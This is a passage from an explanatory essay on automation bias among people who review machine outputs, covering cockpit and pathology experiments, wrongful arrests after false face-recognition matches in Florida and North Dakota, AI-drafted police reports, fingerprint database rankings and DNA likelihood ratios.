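If the detective first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Daniel is the robber, reads a report that puts it at 90, and settles on 60, she has moved 30 of the possible 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate. Being influenced by advice therefore doesn't necessarily mean the detective has made an error. The formula also requires a first estimate, which she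 never forms if the software's answer is already on the first page when she opens the file.

Selective adherence means following the machine when it confirms one's own view. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term alongside "automation bias" in the title of a 2022 paper on public-sector decisions, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. It is the hardest of these failures to spot from statistics, because a detective who rejects matches to people she likes and accepts matches to people she suspects will override the software often enough to look independent. If she already suspected Daniel because of an old conviction, the software's match only reinforced her prejudice.

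Legal negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. If everyone in the unit approves matches in ten seconds, the detective may have followed local custom and still checked far too little for a machine that errs twice in a hundred. Finding out whether the software made her careless would require knowing how she works without it, which the case file rarely shows. Laux and Ruschemeier add that for many decisions, it is hard or impossible to establish what the correct, unbiased result would have been. Experimenters have an advantage because they know the right answer and can take the machine away.

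### The founding experiments

Psychologists first measured complacency in simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant in some sessions, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes in others.

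After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. The constant condition included a routine of low reliability, so a machine apparently doesn't have to be very good to make people complacent. It may only have to perform consistently for a while. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants nothing to do but monitor, the participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

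Unlike that experiment, which compared two kinds of automation, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared working with an automated aid to working without one. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, and Skitka's NASA report details an experiment with that design. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as the aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but that their other instruments were always accurate.

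The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times. General carelessness can't explain the missed events, because the unaided students came from the same pool and hardly missed any.

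Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants out-performed the others, but in the NASA figures this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Netting gains against losses is fair in a simulator, where every response counts the same. In a police unit, the same result might mean that detectives found eleven robbers sooner but arrested six innocent people.

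The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they believed that it announced about 81 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, stresses the difference between subjective trust and objective reliance, which Skitka's students illustrate. Doubt did help somewhat, as students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors. (Skitka's written summary has this the other way round, but the correlations in her results are negative.) A detective who tells a court that she never takes the software on trust may be sincere, but a record of what she opened and compared would be better evidence of how much she relied on it.

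Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though warnings can reduce some errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, students she had warned about both kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

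### How checking declines

The first cause is that people have other work. A detective with a face match also has witnesses to call and other cases to close, and checking a match that is probably correct takes time from that work. In the 1993 study, participants who only had to monitor did so well, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel did not. However, Rosbach and colleagues later noted that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, perhaps because the output is difficult to verify. Comparing two blurred faces may be hard enough to discourage checking even when a detective has time.

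Long runs of correct outputs make the check look unnecessary. If two matches in a hundred are false, there is a 36 per cent chance that fifty in a row will all be true. The order of errors also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A police unit that first tries new software on clear passport-style photographs may teach its detectives to trust the software with poor ones.

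As a reviewer checks less, she also learns less about the machine. In the thousand-match example, the thorough reviewer catches a false match about once in every 60 files she receives. The reviewer who opens 30 per cent of her files catches one in about 210, so the same software looks more than three times as reliable to her. In one version of Raji and Liu's model, which is not a finding about real judges, a judge becomes less responsive to a tool as she sees more of its errors. This should correct misplaced trust, but it depends on her learning the true outcome. If Daniel pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the detective will count the match as a success.

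Objecting is also less rewarding when errors are rare. The thorough reviewer is wrong in about ten of her 26 objections. With only one false match in 1,000, she would object about eleven times and be wrong in ten of them. Colleagues who have to follow up her objections will soon tire of her, and she may come to doubt her own judgment. As the machine improves, a larger share of her objections will be mistaken, and it will be harder for her to keep objecting when the machine is wrong.

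Workload makes all of this worse, though not uniformly. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts worked alone first and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not increase how often a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct human one, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight. Some earlier studies found that people depend more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they depend on it less.

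People also tend to accept a machine's output when rejecting it would mean more work. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Police work often has the same imbalance, because a detective who rejects a match has to explain why and start again, while accepting it quickly provides a suspect. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the study, so the extra effort seems to have mattered more than the money.

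A numerical score can discourage people from checking a result because it makes the result look already checked. Software might report that Daniel's photograph has a similarity score of 0.97. The score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, but it is easy to misread as a 97 per cent chance that Daniel is the robber. The two are very different, especially if the database contains a million faces and several of them score almost as high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the belief that a system's judgement is better than one's own among the reasons people follow incorrect advice. Rosbach's pathologists had the expertise to judge the images themselves, yet the AI's estimate influenced their final figure nearly as much as their own first estimate did.

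Finally, people check less when they think someone or something else is responsible for checking. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. She then tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others worked in 48 pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer errors than the students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a second person with nothing else to do might have caught more. But a criminal case resembles Skitka's experiment, because the detective expects the prosecutor to look at the match again, the prosecutor assumes the detective has already done so, and both have other work.

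### How common it is, and among whom

Newer studies show that automation bias occurs with AI, but its size depends heavily on the setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. In their own experiment, experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7 per cent, compared with 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall, as the aid had done for Skitka's students.

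The 7 per cent figure leaves out some errors a court would want to know about, because it covers only cases in which the expert was right before seeing the AI's answer. It excludes cases in which an expert would have been wrong alone but might have reached the right answer with more effort, and cases in which both the expert and the AI overlooked a problem. It also comes from people who had already examined each image without help, which detectives often have not done.

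Some people are less prone to automation complacency than others. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. But higher confidence during the AI-assisted round was associated with more reliance. If that pattern holds for detectives, a detective's confidence in an identification made after seeing the software's answer is little evidence that they checked it. Among Beck and colleagues' participants, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate, while enthusiasts accepted too many wrong suggestions. A police unit that lets its keenest users review the software's matches may therefore be choosing people who are more likely to accept wrong ones.

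Such results may apply less to professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave workers from an online platform tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the evidence for bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so. Participants who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to check anything, so some of the measured bias may have been indifference.

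This is a serious qualification, but Rosbach's pathologists were experts on a realistic task and still showed the effect. A professional stake also helps only if it depends on being right. A radiologist may find out within weeks that she missed a tumour, but a detective's superiors may reward her for closing cases, and a wrongful arrest may not come to light for years, if ever.

There is also evidence that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be the more common problem. In its own study of people answering questions with a computer's help, they missed opportunities to benefit from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time, and it misled them on 1.7 per cent of opportunities. These figures count against any claim that people always defer to machines. They don't show that over-reliance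 is the smaller danger in a criminal case, because the harm each error does matters as well as how often it occurs. Even the thorough reviewer of the thousand face matches wrongly rejects ten true matches and accepts only four false ones, but each of those four errors wrongly identifies someone, as happened to Daniel.

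## Detectives and the machine's lead

American police have made several real arrests that resemble Daniel's. Face recognition software produced the wrong candidate, a detective accepted the result, and later officials let the case continue. Some of the people arrested have sued, and their lawyers' court papers describe the investigations almost day by day. These papers contain one side's allegations, and the police dispute some of them.

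### What a search returns

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a surveillance camera. The software turns the face into a numerical code called a template and compares it with the templates of the photos in a database. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the software lists the photos that score highest. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for a wrongly arrested man named Robert Dillon, points out that most people on such a list must be the wrong person. At least nine names on a list of ten are wrong, and all ten are wrong if the culprit's photo is not in the database.

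The software searches for resemblance, so the wrong candidates also look like the culprit, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes. FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for police across the state, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

A similarity score of 93 per cent means that two templates are close on a scale the software's designers chose. Other programs use a scale from zero to 1,000. To work out the chance that the two photos show the same person, a detective would also need to know how many strangers score as high. Suppose one stranger in a million would reach 93 per cent against a particular blurry image. A search of 38.5 million people would then return about 38 innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and scores 93 per cent, each candidate has only about a one in 40 chance of being him. With a sharp image and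 a small database, the same score might leave a single plausible candidate. The detective can't tell from the percentage alone which situation she is in.

Police guidance generally treats the result as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone. The training materials for FACES call it "an investigative tool only" and require independent investigation before anyone concludes that a candidate committed the crime. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had a written policy requiring officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the software's results. The ACLU objects that the policy never explained how to make that determination. The policy set no standard for the probe image and did not specify what evidence would count as confirmation.

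### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The restaurant's manager told the investigator, Officer Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. Another officer had used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and O'Connell apparently sent these pictures to neighbouring police agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, James Walters, ran them through face recognition software. In his notes, O'Connell recorded Walters's answer as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

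Walters made the first decision that passed the error on. Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters sent one name and one score, without the other candidates or a warning that the result was only a lead. They found no sign that O'Connell asked for more. It is also uncertain which program was used for the search. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), an earlier version of the lawsuit, linked the search to FACES, while the amended version refers only to a face recognition database. Without knowing the program, nobody outside the police can say what scale the 93 per cent score was on.

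O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell could have checked the footage for the scar, but according to the complaint, he neither did so nor recorded the call in his investigation file.

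In January 2024, an officer showed the restaurant manager six photos, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". More than two months had passed since that night, when she had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the photos to the girl. Biometric Update's *Florida mans facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the police have said two witnesses identified Dillon, but the complaint describes only the manager.

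O'Connell also requested records from the county's licence-plate readers, which had not captured either of Dillon's vehicles from the day before the incident to the day after. This was an independent check because the result did not depend on Dillon's face. The result was fairly weak evidence of innocence, since he could have travelled in another car, but it should have prompted a stronger check, such as his phone's location or the restaurant's payment records.

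The file then shows no activity for six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell sent a warrant request to the local prosecutors at the State Attorney's Office, and Judge London Kite signed the warrant the next day. The application reported the 93 per cent match and added that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". O'Connell left out Dillon's denial, the plate-reader results, the distance to his home and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. Kite could not weigh these facts, but the application did disclose the software match, so the judge could have asked what 93 per cent meant and where Dillon lived.

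A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August and told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that the decision whether to proceed with a warrant was solely the prosecutors'. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose sergeant had supplied the match, said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

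### A line-up built around a lookalike

The manager's choice probably did more than the software's score to make the case look solid. In a photo line-up, police mix the suspect's picture with "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. A witness should be no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any given filler, so picking the suspect is evidence of guilt.

Face recognition undermines that reasoning, as Dillon's lawyers explain. The software selects a suspect who resembles the culprit. Police then select fillers who resemble the suspect. Even an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, because the fillers were never matched to the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well may therefore choose the innocent suspect.

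The effect can be large, as the table illustrates with invented rates. It assumes that 60 of 100 leads are correct and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time. It then compares innocent suspects, whom witnesses pick 5 per cent of the time, with innocent lookalikes chosen by the machine, whom they pick 30 per cent of the time.

| | Ordinary innocent suspects | Machine-chosen lookalikes |
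|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects the witnesses pick | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Innocent suspects the witnesses pick | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Chance that a suspect they pick is guilty | 94% | 71% |

A detective who treats the second kind of line-up like the first will expect one pick in 16 to be wrong, when the true figure is two in seven. The witness's pick does raise the chance of guilt, from 60 per cent to about 71 per cent. But it is not an independent check, because the software selected the face she picked. It would still satisfy a rule that forbids an arrest on a match alone. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photos.

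### Jalil Richardson

Showing the same photos to a second witness helps less than it seems to. In April 2025, a man bought a car from a stranger in a Jacksonville parking lot, discovered it was stolen and reported it to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes the result as an 85 per cent match, but Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom* attributes that figure to Richardson's wife, who was recounting what officers had told her.

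Investigators then showed a line-up to the witness and his brother, the only other investigative step that Reason identifies. With the invented rates above, if two independent witnesses both picked the suspect, the chance of guilt would rise to 99 per cent for an ordinary suspect and 81 per cent for one chosen by the machine. The true figure for a lookalike would probably be below 81 per cent, because someone who looks enough like the culprit to mislead one brother is likely to mislead the other.

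Richardson's employer had time cards that placed him at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. The time cards were a much better check than a second witness because they did not depend on his appearance. He still spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and, after police extradited him, another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors cited the face match before they dropped the case in May 2026, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed* (2026). Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

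The sheriff's office responded that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" in the arrest. The detectives may believe that the line-up persuaded them, but if Richardson was in it only because of the software, the line-up is not evidence that they would have arrested him without the software.

### Angela Lipps and the photo on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. The facial-recognition search for her began with the wrong picture. A West Fargo investigator searched for the photo on one of the fake cards, according to the account of the later lawsuit in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The software, which Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*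 reports came from Clearview AI, returned a social-media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

The photo on a fake card may not show the person who uses it, so even a perfect match would have identified only the woman in the photo. Someone would still have had to compare her with the woman in the banks' surveillance footage. West Fargo's police told MPR News (2026) that they shared the lead at Fargo's request and lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's detectives pursued the lead. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said they had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

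According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, seems to have compared the suspect with Lipps's social-media accounts and driver's licence photo. Lipps's lawyers maintain that her face, build and tattoos differed visibly from those of the woman in the footage, and that no bank witness had identified her. Prosecutors still accepted that there was probable cause, and a judge issued a warrant.

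Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee, although Gulf News notes that part of this time was also for unrelated probation violations. She reached the Fargo-area jail on 30 October. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), Fargo police did not know she was there until 5 December, and they needed her lawyer's consent to interview her. On 12 December her lawyer told them about bank records that cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. A detective interviewed her on 19 December, and she was free on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest.

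Zibolski admitted to "steps we overlooked" in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) and attributed them largely to a lack of training. In court, however, the city denies that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further, though it concedes that the department had neither a written policy on face recognition nor in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By early December 2026, the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss Lipps's $10 million claim, as reported in Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

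The *Facial Recognition Technology Use* chapter of the Fargo Police Department's policy manual tells staff to submit all the probe images from an incident. Doing so would have included the bank footage in the search, but the results would not have shown whether the woman whose photo came back had ever been to North Dakota.

### A correct match to an innocent man

Face recognition can also lead police to an innocent person when the match is right. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports the case of a 38-year-old man she calls "Nick". The photos that led the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to Nick were of him, but an impersonator had sent them. Prosecutors and a judge let the case proceed. It cost Nick $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.

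Comparing Nick's face with the photos again would not have cleared him, because a second detective would also have found a match. The useful question was who had sent the photos, and phone or account records might have shown that. In Silverman and colleagues' terms, whose face is in the photos is a source-level question and who sent them is an activity-level question. The distinction mattered in Lipps's case too. A closer comparison of faces might have saved Dillon, though, because he had a scar.

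### What prosecutors and judges could see

Police in these cases often point to the officials who reviewed their work. Zibolski stressed that the Lipps case had gone to the State's Attorney for review. His successor said prosecutors and a judge had found probable cause for the warrant, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*.

Such reviews are weaker than they sound. A judge reading a warrant application mainly asks whether the facts in it, if true, would justify an arrest. She does not normally see the probe image, hear from the suspect or learn what the detective chose to leave out. Three officials may therefore sign the same summary when only the detective has checked the identification, or when nobody has. Having several officials sign also gives each one a reason to rely on the others.

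Prosecutors eventually ended the cases against Lipps, Richardson and Dillon, but in Lipps's case only after a defence lawyer had found the bank records. A suspect who had an overworked lawyer or kept no records might have waited longer or accepted a plea bargain.

### What the known arrests cannot show

The ACLU's 15 cases date from 2019 to mid-2026. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, later put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*. Nobody knows how many searches police have made or how many arrests followed, so neither number can be turned into an error rate. One detective in Gainesville, Florida, told The Alligator, a local newspaper, that he had run more than 30,000 searches and that about a quarter, or some 7,500, had produced leads. If the known cases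 were the only mistakes in the country, wrongful arrests would be extremely rare.

They are unlikely to be the only ones. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, arrested in 2021, but the public did not hear about it until April 2026. Other people may plead guilty, or never learn that software led the police to them. The list also leaves out every false match that a careful detective rejected, so it can't be used to estimate how often human checks succeed.

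It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the software. In 2014, police twice jailed a Louisiana woman, Ashley Nicole Chiasson, on Florida charges meant for Ashley Odessa Chiasson. A mix-up over names was enough to cause the wrongful arrests. She spent five weeks in jail and received $67,000, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sheriff Pays $67,000 to Woman for Wrongful Arrest* (2014). An officer who leaves a suspect's denial out of a warrant application is also at fault, whether or not the lead came from a computer.

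Face recognition does add a particular danger, however, because it can produce suspects whose only connection to the crime is their looks. An ordinary investigation of a regular customer at a Jacksonville Beach restaurant would hardly have led to a fisherman in Fort Myers. A neighbour named by a witness at least lives nearby, but a database search can return someone 300 miles away. That distance is evidence against the match, and a detective needs a good reason to disregard it.

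### Experiments on matching faces

Experiments, unlike the arrests, can measure how often people choose wrongly from a candidate list. People find the task difficult even without any pressure to agree. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target among the lookalikes that a passport-screening system had selected. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so practice alone evidently does not make a detective good at this task. Specialist facial examiners did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points.

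Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing an earlier decision changes how people judge faces. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photos were to show the same person. Some volunteers saw a label with an earlier decision, "same" or "different", and were told that it came from either a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings toward the earlier decision, and it made no difference whether the supposed source was a computer or a person.

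The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the label seems to have changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. This differs from complacency, because a detective may study Dillon's mugshot for ten minutes and still accept a weaker likeness than she would have without the 93 per cent. Telling her to look more carefully might not correct that. The finding also suggests that a colleague's opinion can be as harmful as a computer's, which matters when one police force passes a match to another.

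More accurate software doesn't remove the problem. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock gave participants the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The system's help made them more accurate, but they never did as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people nearly always judge correctly without help.

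These results support part of Woods's case against human intervention, since on average the participants made the system worse. The results are less relevant to a detective who investigates properly. The participants had only the two faces, which the software had already compared, but a detective can obtain time cards and bank records that the software never used. She loses that advantage if she spends her time re-examining the photos.

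### Risk scores and drafted reports

Detectives and patrol officers also rely on machines that don't analyse faces. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a domestic abuser will attack the same victim again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the system calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection the victim receives. The officer can raise the level if it seems too low. According to the Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), police kept the system's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

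As in the thousand-match example, a high agreement rate does not prove that the officers were complacent. To judge how well they checked the risk levels, a researcher would need to compare how often they raised the level for women who were later attacked and for women who were not. An officer who accepts a false face match may jail an innocent person, but accepting a risk level that is too low may leave a victim without protection.

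Officers checking AI-drafted police reports have an advantage they lack with face matches and risk scores, because they were present at the events. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to correct and sign. An officer who remembers the incident can notice a mistake without further investigation. But a fluent draft may fill gaps in her memory, and the prosecutor who reads the final version will take it as her own account.

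There is little evidence about how well officers review AI-drafted police reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which the software did not make report writing faster. Officers may have used the time they saved on typing to make corrections, but the trial measured speed, not how well they reviewed the drafts. Also in 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept AI-drafted reports, partly because it feared officers would miss errors.

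Outsiders have found the question hard to study because the first draft is often not saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the program did not keep this draft once the officer had finished with it. Without that draft, nobody can tell which sentences the officer wrote, which she corrected and which she left unchanged.

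Two states have passed disclosure laws. Utah's 2025 law requires a police report to state that AI helped to write it and requires the officer to certify that she has checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. An officer can sign Utah's certificate without reading the report. California's rule at least lets a defence lawyer compare the two versions, although an unchanged draft could mean either that the officer never read it or that it needed no corrections.

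## Forensic examiners and the machine's match

A fingerprint examiner who gets a match from a database can compare the two prints on her screen ridge by ridge. A DNA analyst whose software produces a figure of 1.2 million for a mixed sample can't redo the calculation, however careful she is. Either may pass on a wrong result, but complacency means neglecting a check one could have made, so only the fingerprint examiner can be complacent about the match itself.

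Each failure needs its own remedy. If examiners can check the machine's opinion but don't, a laboratory can change how they work, for instance by hiding that opinion from them at first or having a colleague repeat the comparison blind. Neither step helps if the colleague couldn't work out the machine's figure either, and telling the DNA analyst to be more careful would achieve very little. In that case, somebody has to test the software on samples with known answers before a laboratory uses it, and outsiders, including the defence, need a way to examine it.

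### Fingerprints in ranked order

An Automated Fingerprint Identification System, or AFIS, compares a mark left at a crime scene, called a latent, with a database that may hold tens of millions of prints. It ranks the most similar prints and gives each a score. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and decides whether the result is an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. The profession holds that "latent examiners make idents, not AFIS".

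*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether the order of the list affects those decisions. Its 23 participants were working examiners, all qualified to testify in court, who believed they were doing ordinary casework. The study used 160 marks of medium or low quality and lists of 10 or 20 candidates drawn from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. About half the lists contained the true match. It came first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and its position varied between examiners. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match. In total, there were 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012).

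Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print was lower down. They failed to identify it in 502 of 1,832 cases (27.4 per cent). Position alone made no significant difference to the miss rate, which was about 26 per cent at the top and bottom of the list and slightly higher in between. Misses were more common at lower positions only when examiners made the comparison quickly.

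The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these, the examiner had identified more than one person from the same mark, which is impossible, so someone probably clicked the wrong button. The other 12 amount to about one in 300 searches. The rate per comparison was much lower, at one in 4,600, because each search involves many comparisons.

Whether the ranking caused these errors is less clear. The software had put the most similar wrong prints first, so examiners may have chosen them for their resemblance rather than their rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists where the true match was lower down, but an examiner can overlook the true match and still be misled by the best lookalike. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists. The 31 false identifications were again concentrated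 near the top, but the researchers did not measure the effect of position separately for the shuffled lists.

A third experiment, with 55,220 comparisons, varied the order and the scores together. The position of the true match had no significant effect on how long examiners looked at it or how often they missed it. The clearest result of the first experiment did not recur, so the evidence for a ranking effect is weaker than that experiment alone suggests.

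Spending less time on low-ranked candidates isn't necessarily complacent either, because most real matches come first on the list. Dror and Wertheim did not recommend shuffling the list without research into what examiners would lose. They also warned against treating their figures as error rates for ordinary casework, because they had chosen poor marks and a small database. The missed matches are still a concern, because a print that an examiner wrongly excludes could have cleared another suspect.

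### Brandon Mayfield

As fingerprint databases grow, they contain closer lookalikes, as face recognition databases do. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its own database and got 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified him as the source of the print, and two colleagues agreed, as did an expert appointed by the court on his behalf. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, although the Spanish police had already reported that their comparison was negative. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI apologised.

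AFIS ranked three other people above Mayfield, and the examiners did compare the prints, although his case is sometimes treated as an example of deference to a computer. Dror and Wertheim point instead to the remarkable similarity between the two prints, which the FBI found only because AFIS can search so many. Examiners therefore need a stricter standard for a suspect found through a database search than for one police found another way. Dror and Wertheim looked at the guidelines of professional bodies and dozens of laboratories and found no advice on how to adjust the standard.

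The United States Justice Department's Inspector General later found that once the examiners had noticed the resemblance, they began to see details of Mayfield's print in unclear parts of the mark. The colleague who verified the identification also knew what the first examiner had concluded.

### What a likelihood ratio means

Laboratories compare DNA at a set of locations where people often differ. Everyone has two variants at each location, one from each parent, and these appear as peaks on a chart. When several people have touched an object, their peaks overlap, and the chart doesn't show which peaks belong to whom. If there is little DNA, some variants may not appear, and background noise can produce peaks that look real.

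Probabilistic genotyping software considers which combinations of people could have produced the chart. It then compares two explanations of the data by calculating a likelihood ratio, as *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes. In a typical case:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

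A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. It does not mean the odds that he contributed are 1,000 to one, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

An invented example shows how much can depend on an assumption. A faint stain from one person shows only variant 13 at a location where the suspect has variants 13 and 14. If he left the stain, his 14 was not detected. If someone else did, that person may have two copies of 13, or one copy and another variant that was not detected. If one in ten copies in the population is a 13, then 1 per cent of people have two copies and 18 per cent have one. For simplicity, the table assumes that a person with two copies always shows a 13.

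| Chance that a single variant goes missing | Probability of the data if the suspect left the stain | Probability of the data if someone else did | Likelihood ratio | Ratio over ten such locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0118 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.048 | 4.4 | 2.7 million |

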